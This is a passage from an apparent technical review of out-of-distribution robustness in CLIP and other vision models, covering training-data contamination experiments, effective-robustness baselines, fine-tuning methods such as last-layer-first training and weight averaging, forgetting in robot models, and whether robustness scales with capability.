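LAION had few images closer to the three photographic test sets than ImageNet's training images were, so there was little to remove, and near copies can't explain much of CLIP's performance on those sets. For sketches, the CLIP model trained without the 8.3 million images scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 31 points. It was about 36 before the removal, so the closest matches accounted for roughly a seventh of the advantage.

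Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise, but another of their experiments suggests that much of the variety in LAION contributes little to scores on six ImageNet test sets. They trained a CLIP model on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to those test sets, and it did about as well on them as a model trained on all 200 million.

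They also pointed out a limit of the main experiment, which deletes a web sketch of a dog if it closely resembles a test sketch but leaves most sketches of other things. They did not claim to have removed sketches as a category, and doubted that anyone could do so cleanly. That would require a nearly perfect classifier for drawings, and it is unclear whether a tattoo, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph, should count as a drawing.

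### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a classifier and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways training data can spoil a test. Sample contamination means the training data contain copies or near copies of test images, while domain contamination means they contain other images of the same kind, such as sketches of different objects by different people. The 2023 experiment had dealt with sample contamination but left domain contamination mostly in place.

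The new experiment divided images into photographs and renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. The main criterion was texture. An image that preserved fine texture counted as a photograph, even if it was blurry or had a watermark, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. Images with elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, went into a third, ambiguous class. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority verdict matched the original label 93% of the time.

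Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels and set the confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted were correct. At this threshold, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. After the 2023 experiment removed the close matches for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions. That is about 12 million images, or roughly three quarters of the clear renditions present before the removal.

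They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier accepted as photographs, and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also had to clean the test sets. In one collection of "paintings", 101 of the 1,000 images they checked were photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (57 million pairs) | Photographic tests | Rendition tests |
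|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained only on photographs, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Its accuracy on photographs did not fall, so the model had not simply learned less about what objects look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the photographs-only model was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on a random sample on most rendition tests. These results give no sign that more photographs would close the gap, at least in this range.

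Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on photographs were as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, they lost most of their effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

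The paper's results don't support a claim that strong. The rendition tests have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would score well under 1%, but a model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 17.8%. A model trained only on photographs might score somewhat lower, because the classifier used to select them was imperfect and probably let some renditions through. On a separate set of LAION images, 95% of those it accepted as photographs were photographs. The photographs and renditions used for training may also show different objects, which the experiment didn't control for. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the main result, that most of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on having seen drawings.

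#### How many renditions are enough

The two sets of images could also be mixed in different proportions. As the table shows, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Models trained on mixtures had effective robustness between that of models trained on either set alone, as Nguyen and colleagues had found for mixtures of web sources. But a model with intermediate effective robustness can still have nearly the best accuracy available on both kinds of test.

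The best ratio of renditions to photographs is uncertain because the paper gives two different ranges for it. The range is 1:3 to 1:1 in the text but 1:1 to 3:1 in the caption of the corresponding plot, and only 1:1 fits both. The best ratio also depends on weighting the two kinds of test equally, which few users would do.

In a further experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the number of photographs fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helps models recognize renditions, though much less per image than training on renditions does.

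### Learning one style from others

Training on photographs alone is a severe test because the model sees only one style. If diverse training data improves robustness, a model trained on photographs, paintings and clip art should do better on sketches, even if it has never seen one. The 2023 experiment also did not settle whether a model trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can recognise a sketched dog.

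In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested both. They trained CLIP models on ordinary captioned photographs plus images from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 classes as photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and very crude "quickdraw" doodles. The training sets were similar in size, so only their composition changed. The test always used sketches of the same classes, and the model had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes.

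| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches including the test classes | 44.3% |

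The second row is the best evidence in this literature that diversity itself helps. The model was trained without DomainNet sketches, yet the other styles closed about 40% of the gap between the photographs-only score and the score of a model that had seen sketches of the test classes. It is debatable how unfamiliar the sketches still were, since clip art and doodles are also line drawings. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, some helped a lot and others slightly lowered accuracy, so the benefit depends on how the added style relates to the tested one as well as on the number of styles.

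The third row shows that, surprisingly, training on sketches of some classes did not improve accuracy on sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of classes, the model can learn that any sketch must belong to that set, and then wrongly assign sketches of new classes to it. Replacing those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers raised accuracy by about 8 points, which fits this explanation. Training on these replacement sketches together with the other styles brought the model about 70% of the way to the highest score.

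This also helps reconcile the two experiments on LAION. The 2023 experiment removed the closest sketches of the test classes from the training data but kept millions of other drawings, much as in the sixth row of the table. Kempf and colleagues propose that accuracy stayed high there because the model could combine known styles with known objects, but they caution that other factors could have contributed. They trained their own models on between half a million and 10 million pairs, far fewer than a full-size CLIP uses.

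The combination failed for doodles. A model whose training data included doodles of only some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but 1.7% of doodles of the remaining classes. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer features and fewer important neurons with other styles than those styles shared with one another. The model had apparently learned to process doodles separately, so training on photographs and paintings of the remaining classes did not help it recognise doodles of them.

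Pretraining frequency may also limit such combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on concept combinations that appear in real benchmarks but never in the pretraining data, and links success to how often the individual concepts appear in pretraining. On this account, a model can combine concepts it has never seen together, but does so more reliably with concepts it has seen often.

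#### Cheaper and less complete ways to remove data

Training the 28 or so CLIP models behind the photographs-only experiment took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* avoided retraining from scratch by making a trained CLIP model forget. It continued ordinary training on 595,000 image and caption pairs while adjusting the image network until a second network could not tell DomainNet's images from random noise. Accuracy on sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model given the same extra training without the forgetting. ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on DomainNet's photographs fell by more than 7 points. The procedure evidently damages general skills as well as knowledge of a style, so it is only a rough substitute for training without the images.

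Models that combine an image network with a language model raise a further problem, because the language model may supply information missing from the images. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes filtering chosen concepts out of such a model's fine-tuning data. The filter drops an image-text pair if the text names the object or if a CLIP model finds the image too similar to "a photo of" it. The image check catches wrongly captioned pairs, such as a zebra captioned as a giraffe. The filter removed at most 9% of the data. Afterwards, the language model could still recognise the held-out concepts from questions about them, and the paper warns that the filter may have missed less direct leaks.

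### Changing the reference test

All of these comparisons use ImageNet as the in-distribution test, even for models that never trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of using a different in-distribution test. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, the collection of Flickr photographs. They made a test set that matched YFCC by holding out some of its images and labelling them from their captions, much as Fang and colleagues had done.

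With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, as Fang and colleagues had found. With YFCC as the reference, the order reversed and the ImageNet models were mostly on top. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Model | ImageNet | YFCC test | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 52% | 35% | 40% |
| Trained on YFCC | 45% | 45% | 40% |

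Both models reached 40% OOD accuracy, but the YFCC model had lower accuracy on ImageNet and the ImageNet model had lower accuracy on the YFCC test. Each model therefore appears more robust when judged by the other's test. A model has an advantage on the test that matches its own training data, which raises the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for it and makes it look less robust.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both reference tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on them, the baseline is

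logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

On logit scales, this baseline is a plane instead of a line, and a model's effective robustness is its height above the plane. In the example, a plane with w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.4 and b = −0.21 predicts 39.9% for both models, so both have almost no effective robustness.

To fit real planes, they trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two in many proportions. The next table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. The last four rows are averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

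| Comparison | Models | One reference test | Two reference tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, tested on CIFAR-10.2 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| | Trained on ImageNet | 3.91 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

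With two references, the differences nearly disappear. The plane also fits the models far better where the line fit poorly. In the comparison with LAION, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

These values are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, who fitted their baseline only to standard ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to all the models in a comparison, which is why, with one reference test, the models trained on the reference dataset itself (CIFAR-10 in the first comparison, ImageNet in the other two) have negative values. The averages in the last column were also bound to be fairly small, because fitting a regression minimizes its errors on the models used in the fit. Models left out of the fit provide a better check. For CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although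 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

On ImageNetV2, the advantage of the OpenCLIP models fell from 4.7 points to 0.4 for those trained on LAION and from 4.0 to −0.3 for those trained on YFCC. Drawings in the training data can't explain the original advantage, because ImageNetV2 consists of photographs. It seems more likely that ImageNet models owe part of their ImageNet score to regularities of that dataset and lose that part when the dataset changes. This weakens the earlier finding that models trained only on photographs kept their effective robustness on photographic shifts, because that robustness was measured only against ImageNet.

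The second reference test is taken from LAION and, like LAION, probably contains drawings and other renditions. A model's accuracy on it therefore partly measures how well the model handles them, and subtracting what this accuracy predicts removes that skill from the result. The zero in the table means that a LAION model's accuracy on sketches is about what its accuracy on LAION-like data predicts, but the model still recognises far more sketches than an ImageNet model does.

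The method is also limited in practice because it needs a test set that matches each model's training data, and OpenAI never released the data used to train the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues add that the OOD tests may no longer be out of distribution for models trained on web data.

### Coverage and generalisation

These experiments can be read as showing that a model is robust enough if its training data cover the situations in which people will use it. Someone searching an archive for drawings of bicycles has no reason to care whether the model saw similar drawings in training. If web data contain most of the situations a model will face, training on them solves most of the practical problem, whether or not the result is called robustness. *OODBench* (2026) argues that for models trained on the web, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data has become ill-defined,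 and that unfamiliarity depends on what a given model has learned.

The other reading is that a good score on a style the model has seen is weak evidence of how it will handle a shift missing from its training data. This matters most where the web has few examples, as with a new medical scanner or a camera in an unusual place. Results from Teterwak and colleagues show how uneven coverage can be. Without any fine-tuning, their CLIP model scored 97.0% on the four picture styles of PACS, almost the same as the 97.2% of a model fine-tuned on data that included the test style. On the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, it scored 33.2%, while the corresponding fine-tuned model scored 92.4%.

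The experiments are consistent with both readings, but the second is safer to rely on for anyone who can't check what a model was trained on. CLIP's score on ImageNet-Sketch measures how well it handles sketches, but overstates how well it would handle a new kind of image. The model trained only on photographs gives a rough idea of how large the overstatement is. Inflation doesn't account for the whole score, since Kempf and colleagues found real gains on a style they had held out.

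The most direct way to test unfamiliar shifts is to invent new ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that older tests of blur, noise and similar corruptions no longer serve this purpose, because such images are easy to find in LAION. They designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images were considerably further from LAION than the older corrupted images (about 70 versus 40).

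The 58 models that Li and colleagues tested did much worse on these images than on the older corruptions, and differed more from one another. But the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, who sorted the same kinds of images into 16 broad categories in a laboratory. The best model was far ahead on stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, while humans beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used cues such as the background, so a high score does not mean that they see objects as people do.

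This is evidence against the view that web-trained models can only handle what was in their training data, though training on the distortions still helps a lot. One large model, pretrained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly and averaged 57% across the six distortions. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on other images with the same distortions, it averaged 88%.

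## Fine-tuning experiments: how pretrained robustness is kept or lost

Most of the CLIP results above are zero-shot. In practice, people usually fine-tune a pretrained model on their own labelled data, because this makes it much more accurate on their task. CLIP's robustness is of little use to them if fine-tuning removes it.

### Robustness fades as accuracy rises

Radford and colleagues found that even light fine-tuning removed most of CLIP's robustness. They left CLIP's image network unchanged and used ImageNet's training images to train only a new last layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each class. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved clearly on ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet, but fell on four others, by 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) to 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

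They also trained last layers on fewer images. With 16 images per class, the model was as accurate on ImageNet as zero-shot CLIP but less robust, so robustness starts to fall before ImageNet accuracy improves.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet and larger datasets, and on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, although some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Changing the learning rate or the loss, or training only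 the last layer instead of the whole network, made little difference.

Larger networks and larger pretraining collections gave higher peaks, but OOD accuracy did not fall as the peak passed. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 shows how both can be true:

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896

The baseline predicts 57.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 70% ID accuracy, and 68.8% for one with 80%. If fine-tuning raises a model's ID accuracy from 70% to 80% and its OOD accuracy from 62% to 69%, its OOD accuracy improves by 7 points, but its effective robustness drops from 4.8 points to 0.2.

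Andreassen and colleagues also tested Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP lies above the line because it makes unusual mistakes. The ordinary models all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. A JFT model at its peak got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The guess looks correct, but unusual mistakes are not enough for robustness. CLIP with a retrained last layer still disagreed with ordinary models more than they disagreed with one another, but had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

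Reducing how much a model forgets of its pretraining task evidently doesn't preserve its effective robustness during fine-tuning. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

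Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained models kept some effective robustness after fine-tuning on iWildCam, but not on CIFAR-10.2 or FMoW. They conjectured that ImageNet's varied camera viewpoints explained the difference. Pretraining still raised both ID and OOD accuracy on all three datasets. The line relating ID to OOD accuracy on iWildCam also shifted with the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during fine-tuning.

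Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, checked whether the advantage on iWildCam faded with longer fine-tuning and found no particular trend across epochs.

### Training the last layer first

One explanation for the loss is that fine-tuning a network for a new task usually means adding a last layer with random weights and then training the whole network at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the random layer damages the features beneath it. While that layer is still poor, training also changes those features to reduce the errors, but only for the kinds of input in the training data.

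A tiny model with invented numbers shows the effect. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Pretraining produced the feature x₁ + x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by a weight v. The correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂). In every training example, x₂ is zero.

- If only the last layer is trained, v becomes 2 and the model is correct everywhere.
- In full fine-tuning from v = 0, both v and the feature's weight on x₁, called b, change until v · b = 2. Training in very small steps keeps b² − v² at its starting value of 1, so v ends at 1.25 and b at 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, because no training example involves x₂. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is perfect on the training data and more than a third too low when only x₂ is present.
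- If the last layer is trained first, v is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins. There is no error left to correct, so the feature stays intact.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. When the pretrained features are good and the OOD data vary in directions missing from the training data, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above a lower bound throughout training. Their proof that the two-step method avoids this error covers only perfect features, for which training the last layer alone would be enough.

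They then tested the methods on ten distribution shifts, with networks pretrained by CLIP or by methods that use no labels. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests. As the theory predicts, the exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two tests closest to their training data. The largest gain was on DomainNet, where networks fine-tuned on sketches were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% there, and the two-step method scored 80.7%.

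Kumar and colleagues also measured the distortion directly. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. More convincingly, the two-step method moved both by less than a tenth as much. With early stopping, full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. This was true even though they chose the stopping point by OOD accuracy, which a real user couldn't do.

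Training only the last layer can leave a model less robust than full fine-tuning does. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on images in six styles. Training only the last layer gave the lowest OOD robustness (61%), and full fine-tuning gave the highest (73%). These results are consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory, in which frozen features help only if they already suit the task.

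### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

CLIP doesn't need a random last layer, because one can be built from sentences that name the classes. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from this layer in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, but full fine-tuning still reduced CLIP's average accuracy under five natural shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%. A bad starting layer therefore can't be the only cause of the damage.

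Their remedy is to fine-tune the model as usual and then average every weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original.

The last column of the table uses the line from Andreassen and colleagues. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

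| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 5.8 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% | −0.1 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% | 1.8 |

The averaged model does better than either of the two models it combines, both on ImageNet and on the average of the five shifts. On ImageNetV2, averaging reduces the loss of effective robustness, but the model keeps about a third of what zero-shot CLIP had.

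Averaging also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on other data, by 3.5 points on later satellite images and 6.2 points on photographs from new cameras, while lowering in-distribution performance by at most 0.3 points. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both tasks, so averaging with the original model can help even when that model is a poor classifier.

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing, so the success of averaging here is surprising. Fine-tuning seems to keep a model close enough to its starting point that accuracy stays high along the straight path between the original and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues examined the simpler case in which only the last layer changes, where averaging weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model was more confident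 under distribution shift and the fine-tuned one was more confident on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the combined prediction on the images it handled better.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies up to 8 points apart under shift, so comparing the models on ImageNet alone couldn't have shown which to use.

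The method needs an original model that can already do the task. Models pretrained only on images have no zero-shot classifier, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains a last layer for them and uses the resulting model as the starting point.

### Which pretraining data matter after fine-tuning

For zero-shot models, the source of the training images largely determined robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues tested which properties of the pretraining data still matter after fine-tuning on iWildCam, where pretraining has a lasting benefit. They pretrained ordinary classifiers on altered versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam's 129,809 training images.

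The number of pretraining images had the largest effect. With 5,000 images, the fine-tuned models were about as robust as models trained from scratch. With 25,000 images, a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, they were clearly more robust, and larger pretraining sets increased robustness further.

Finer labels also helped, but less. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered robustness slightly. Even with only five classes, the pretrained models remained much more robust than models trained from scratch.

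Other changes had almost no effect:

- Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, although iWildCam is about animals.
- At a fixed total, it made no difference whether the images came from many classes or from fewer classes with more images each.
- Within each class, drawing images from a third as many subclasses did not reduce robustness.
- iNaturalist was no better than ImageNet.

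Pretraining on artificial images also improved robustness. With 150,000 images, pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs, but with a million, the generated images did slightly worse. Computer-drawn fractals helped much less, but still gave more robustness than no pretraining. Fractals have no camera viewpoint, so Miller and colleagues' conjecture can't be the whole explanation.

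CLIP models fell on the same line as the models pretrained on ImageNet, whether they were OpenAI's models, trained on 400 million images, or models trained on 15 million from YFCC or LAION. Pretraining on 300 times as much data as ImageNet made no visible difference to effective robustness on iWildCam, so the benefit of more data must level off somewhere. The differences between web sources that Nguyen and colleagues found in zero-shot models also disappeared. These results come from a single task, and Ramanujan and colleagues consider it an open question why pretraining changes the line there but not on FMoW.

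### Unfamiliar inputs and biased training data

A possible answer is that pretraining helps only when the new inputs differ from anything in the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, derive this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Suppose that the training inputs vary in only some of the possible directions. Gradient descent then reaches the weights

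ŵ = w_ref + P⊥ w_init

The first term, w_ref, depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights w_init that lies in directions in which the training data do not vary. If every training photograph was taken in daylight, for instance, the weights that matter only at night keep their pretrained values. In directions in which the data do vary, the initial weights have no effect on the final classifier, so if most of the cats in the data are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, pretraining won't stop the classifier from using the background.

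Deep networks followed the same rule in experiments on altered versions of ImageNet. Fine-tuned models had almost no effective robustness when a colour tint predicted the label in training but not in the test, or when only the class frequencies changed. They had substantial effective robustness when the test images had a tint absent from training or were upside down.

Natural shifts usually mix both problems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish each shifted test set from ImageNet, then used it to separate familiar images, which look like they could have come from ImageNet, from unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. On ImageNetV2, the models had little effective robustness on either group, and none exceeded 1.8 points on the whole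 test set, although one had been pretrained on two billion captioned images. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, so its difficulty probably has little to do with unfamiliar kinds of images.

If pretraining doesn't correct biases, the fine-tuning data have to. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, and fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave very little effective robustness on the worst group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change blond hair to another colour or the reverse. Fine-tuning on these 64 images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though none showed a man. Models trained from scratch on such edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more pairs to reach similar accuracy.

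The two remedies can also complement each other. On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined CLIP pretraining with retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each region. Each method alone raised effective robustness, but the combination raised it most, and the two methods mostly corrected errors on different images.

However, pretraining helps with an unfamiliar kind of input only if the pretraining data included something similar. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained a last layer on CLIP's features to recognise handwritten digits, then added random noise to the test images. On clean digits, CLIP was as accurate as a network trained from scratch, but at the mildest noise level it was more than 40 points less accurate. CLIP did much better than the other network on strongly rotated digits, probably because rotated objects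 are common in web photographs and this kind of noise is rare.

### When more pretraining leads to larger losses

A model that starts with more robustness can lose more of it during fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models separately on each of eight ImageNet variants, such as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and tested them on the other seven. They recorded the average change in accuracy, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness.

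Before this fine-tuning, a model pretrained on two billion LAION images had the highest accuracy on most of the variants. Afterwards, it was less accurate on average than models pretrained on much smaller collections. The reversal also occurred with 400 million LAION images, but not with 100 million or with classifiers pretrained on labelled images. It appeared when the fine-tuning dataset was small, which is when people rely most on pretraining.

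The remedies helped here too. For a model pretrained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other variants by 1.3 points. Training the last layer first raised it by 2.3 points, weight averaging by 3.6, and averaging the original model with three differently fine-tuned versions by 3.9. For the model pretrained on two billion images, training only the last layer worked best.

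### Language models and robots

Recent research on language models mostly measures forgetting, the loss of skills outside the new task, which is related to robustness but not the same. In *TurtleAI* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2-VL models to write drawing programs improved them on real examples of that task but made them worse at general programming. The drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 72-billion-parameter one.

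Training a vision-language model to control a robot is a more drastic change, because its outputs become movements instead of words. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's score on a test of recognising objects in images fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after this training. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score is weak evidence of how well it could still recognise the objects. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found a more selective loss in another robot model. Its knowledge of traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols declined most, while its knowledge of colours survived, probably because robot training data rarely involve such symbols but often involve colours.

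Results conflict on whether mixing general data into the training prevents such losses. It failed in *TwinBrainVLA*, even with equal amounts of general and robot data. But *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) used it to preserve general knowledge while training vision-language models to reason, continually adjusting the weight of each objective. *Actions as Language* (2025) avoided most of the forgetting by describing robot movements in words and restricting training to small, low-rank changes to the weights. The restriction seems to account for most of the benefit, since a version that represented movements differently kept similar scores on questions about images.

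*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whose answers become less varied as training continues. Averaging the weights of early and late versions of a model kept the early version's variety and the late version's accuracy, and gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

Even a model that forgets almost nothing may lose robustness. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies reporting almost no forgetting in robot models had tested the old tasks only under their original conditions, so it retests those tasks under controlled changes. Andreassen and colleagues had already given a reason for such tests in an experiment with ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where their model kept most of its old skill but none of the extra robustness.

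## Whether robustness comes free with capability

The training that lifted models like CLIP above the ImageNet line also made them more capable in general. Robustness might therefore improve by itself as developers build stronger models, and safety researchers could leave it alone. This idea combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- OOD accuracy rises with general ability.
- The gap between ID and OOD accuracy closes.
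- Other properties that people call robustness, such as resisting adversarial inputs or recognising unfamiliar ones, improve too.

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in distribution and 20%, 25% and 30% out of distribution. The more capable models do better out of distribution, but the gap between the two scores grows from 50 to 60 points. The scores also don't measure how the models would respond to an adversarial attack.

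### The argument for leaving robustness to scale

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models will still have. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that take advantage of this tend to overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of computing. A weakness that shrinks as models grow may disappear without special effort, so working on it takes time away from problems that persist or get worse. The paper also warns that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which it calls safetywashing.

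To find out which problems shrink with scale, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores on each test to have mean 0 and variance 1, and combined them into one number per model:

capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ · zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j. The weights wⱼ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy instead.

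Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher means safer. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older classifier got wrong) | 0.98 |
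| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| ANLI (sentence pairs chosen to fool older language models) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Calibration error on exam questions | 0.20 |
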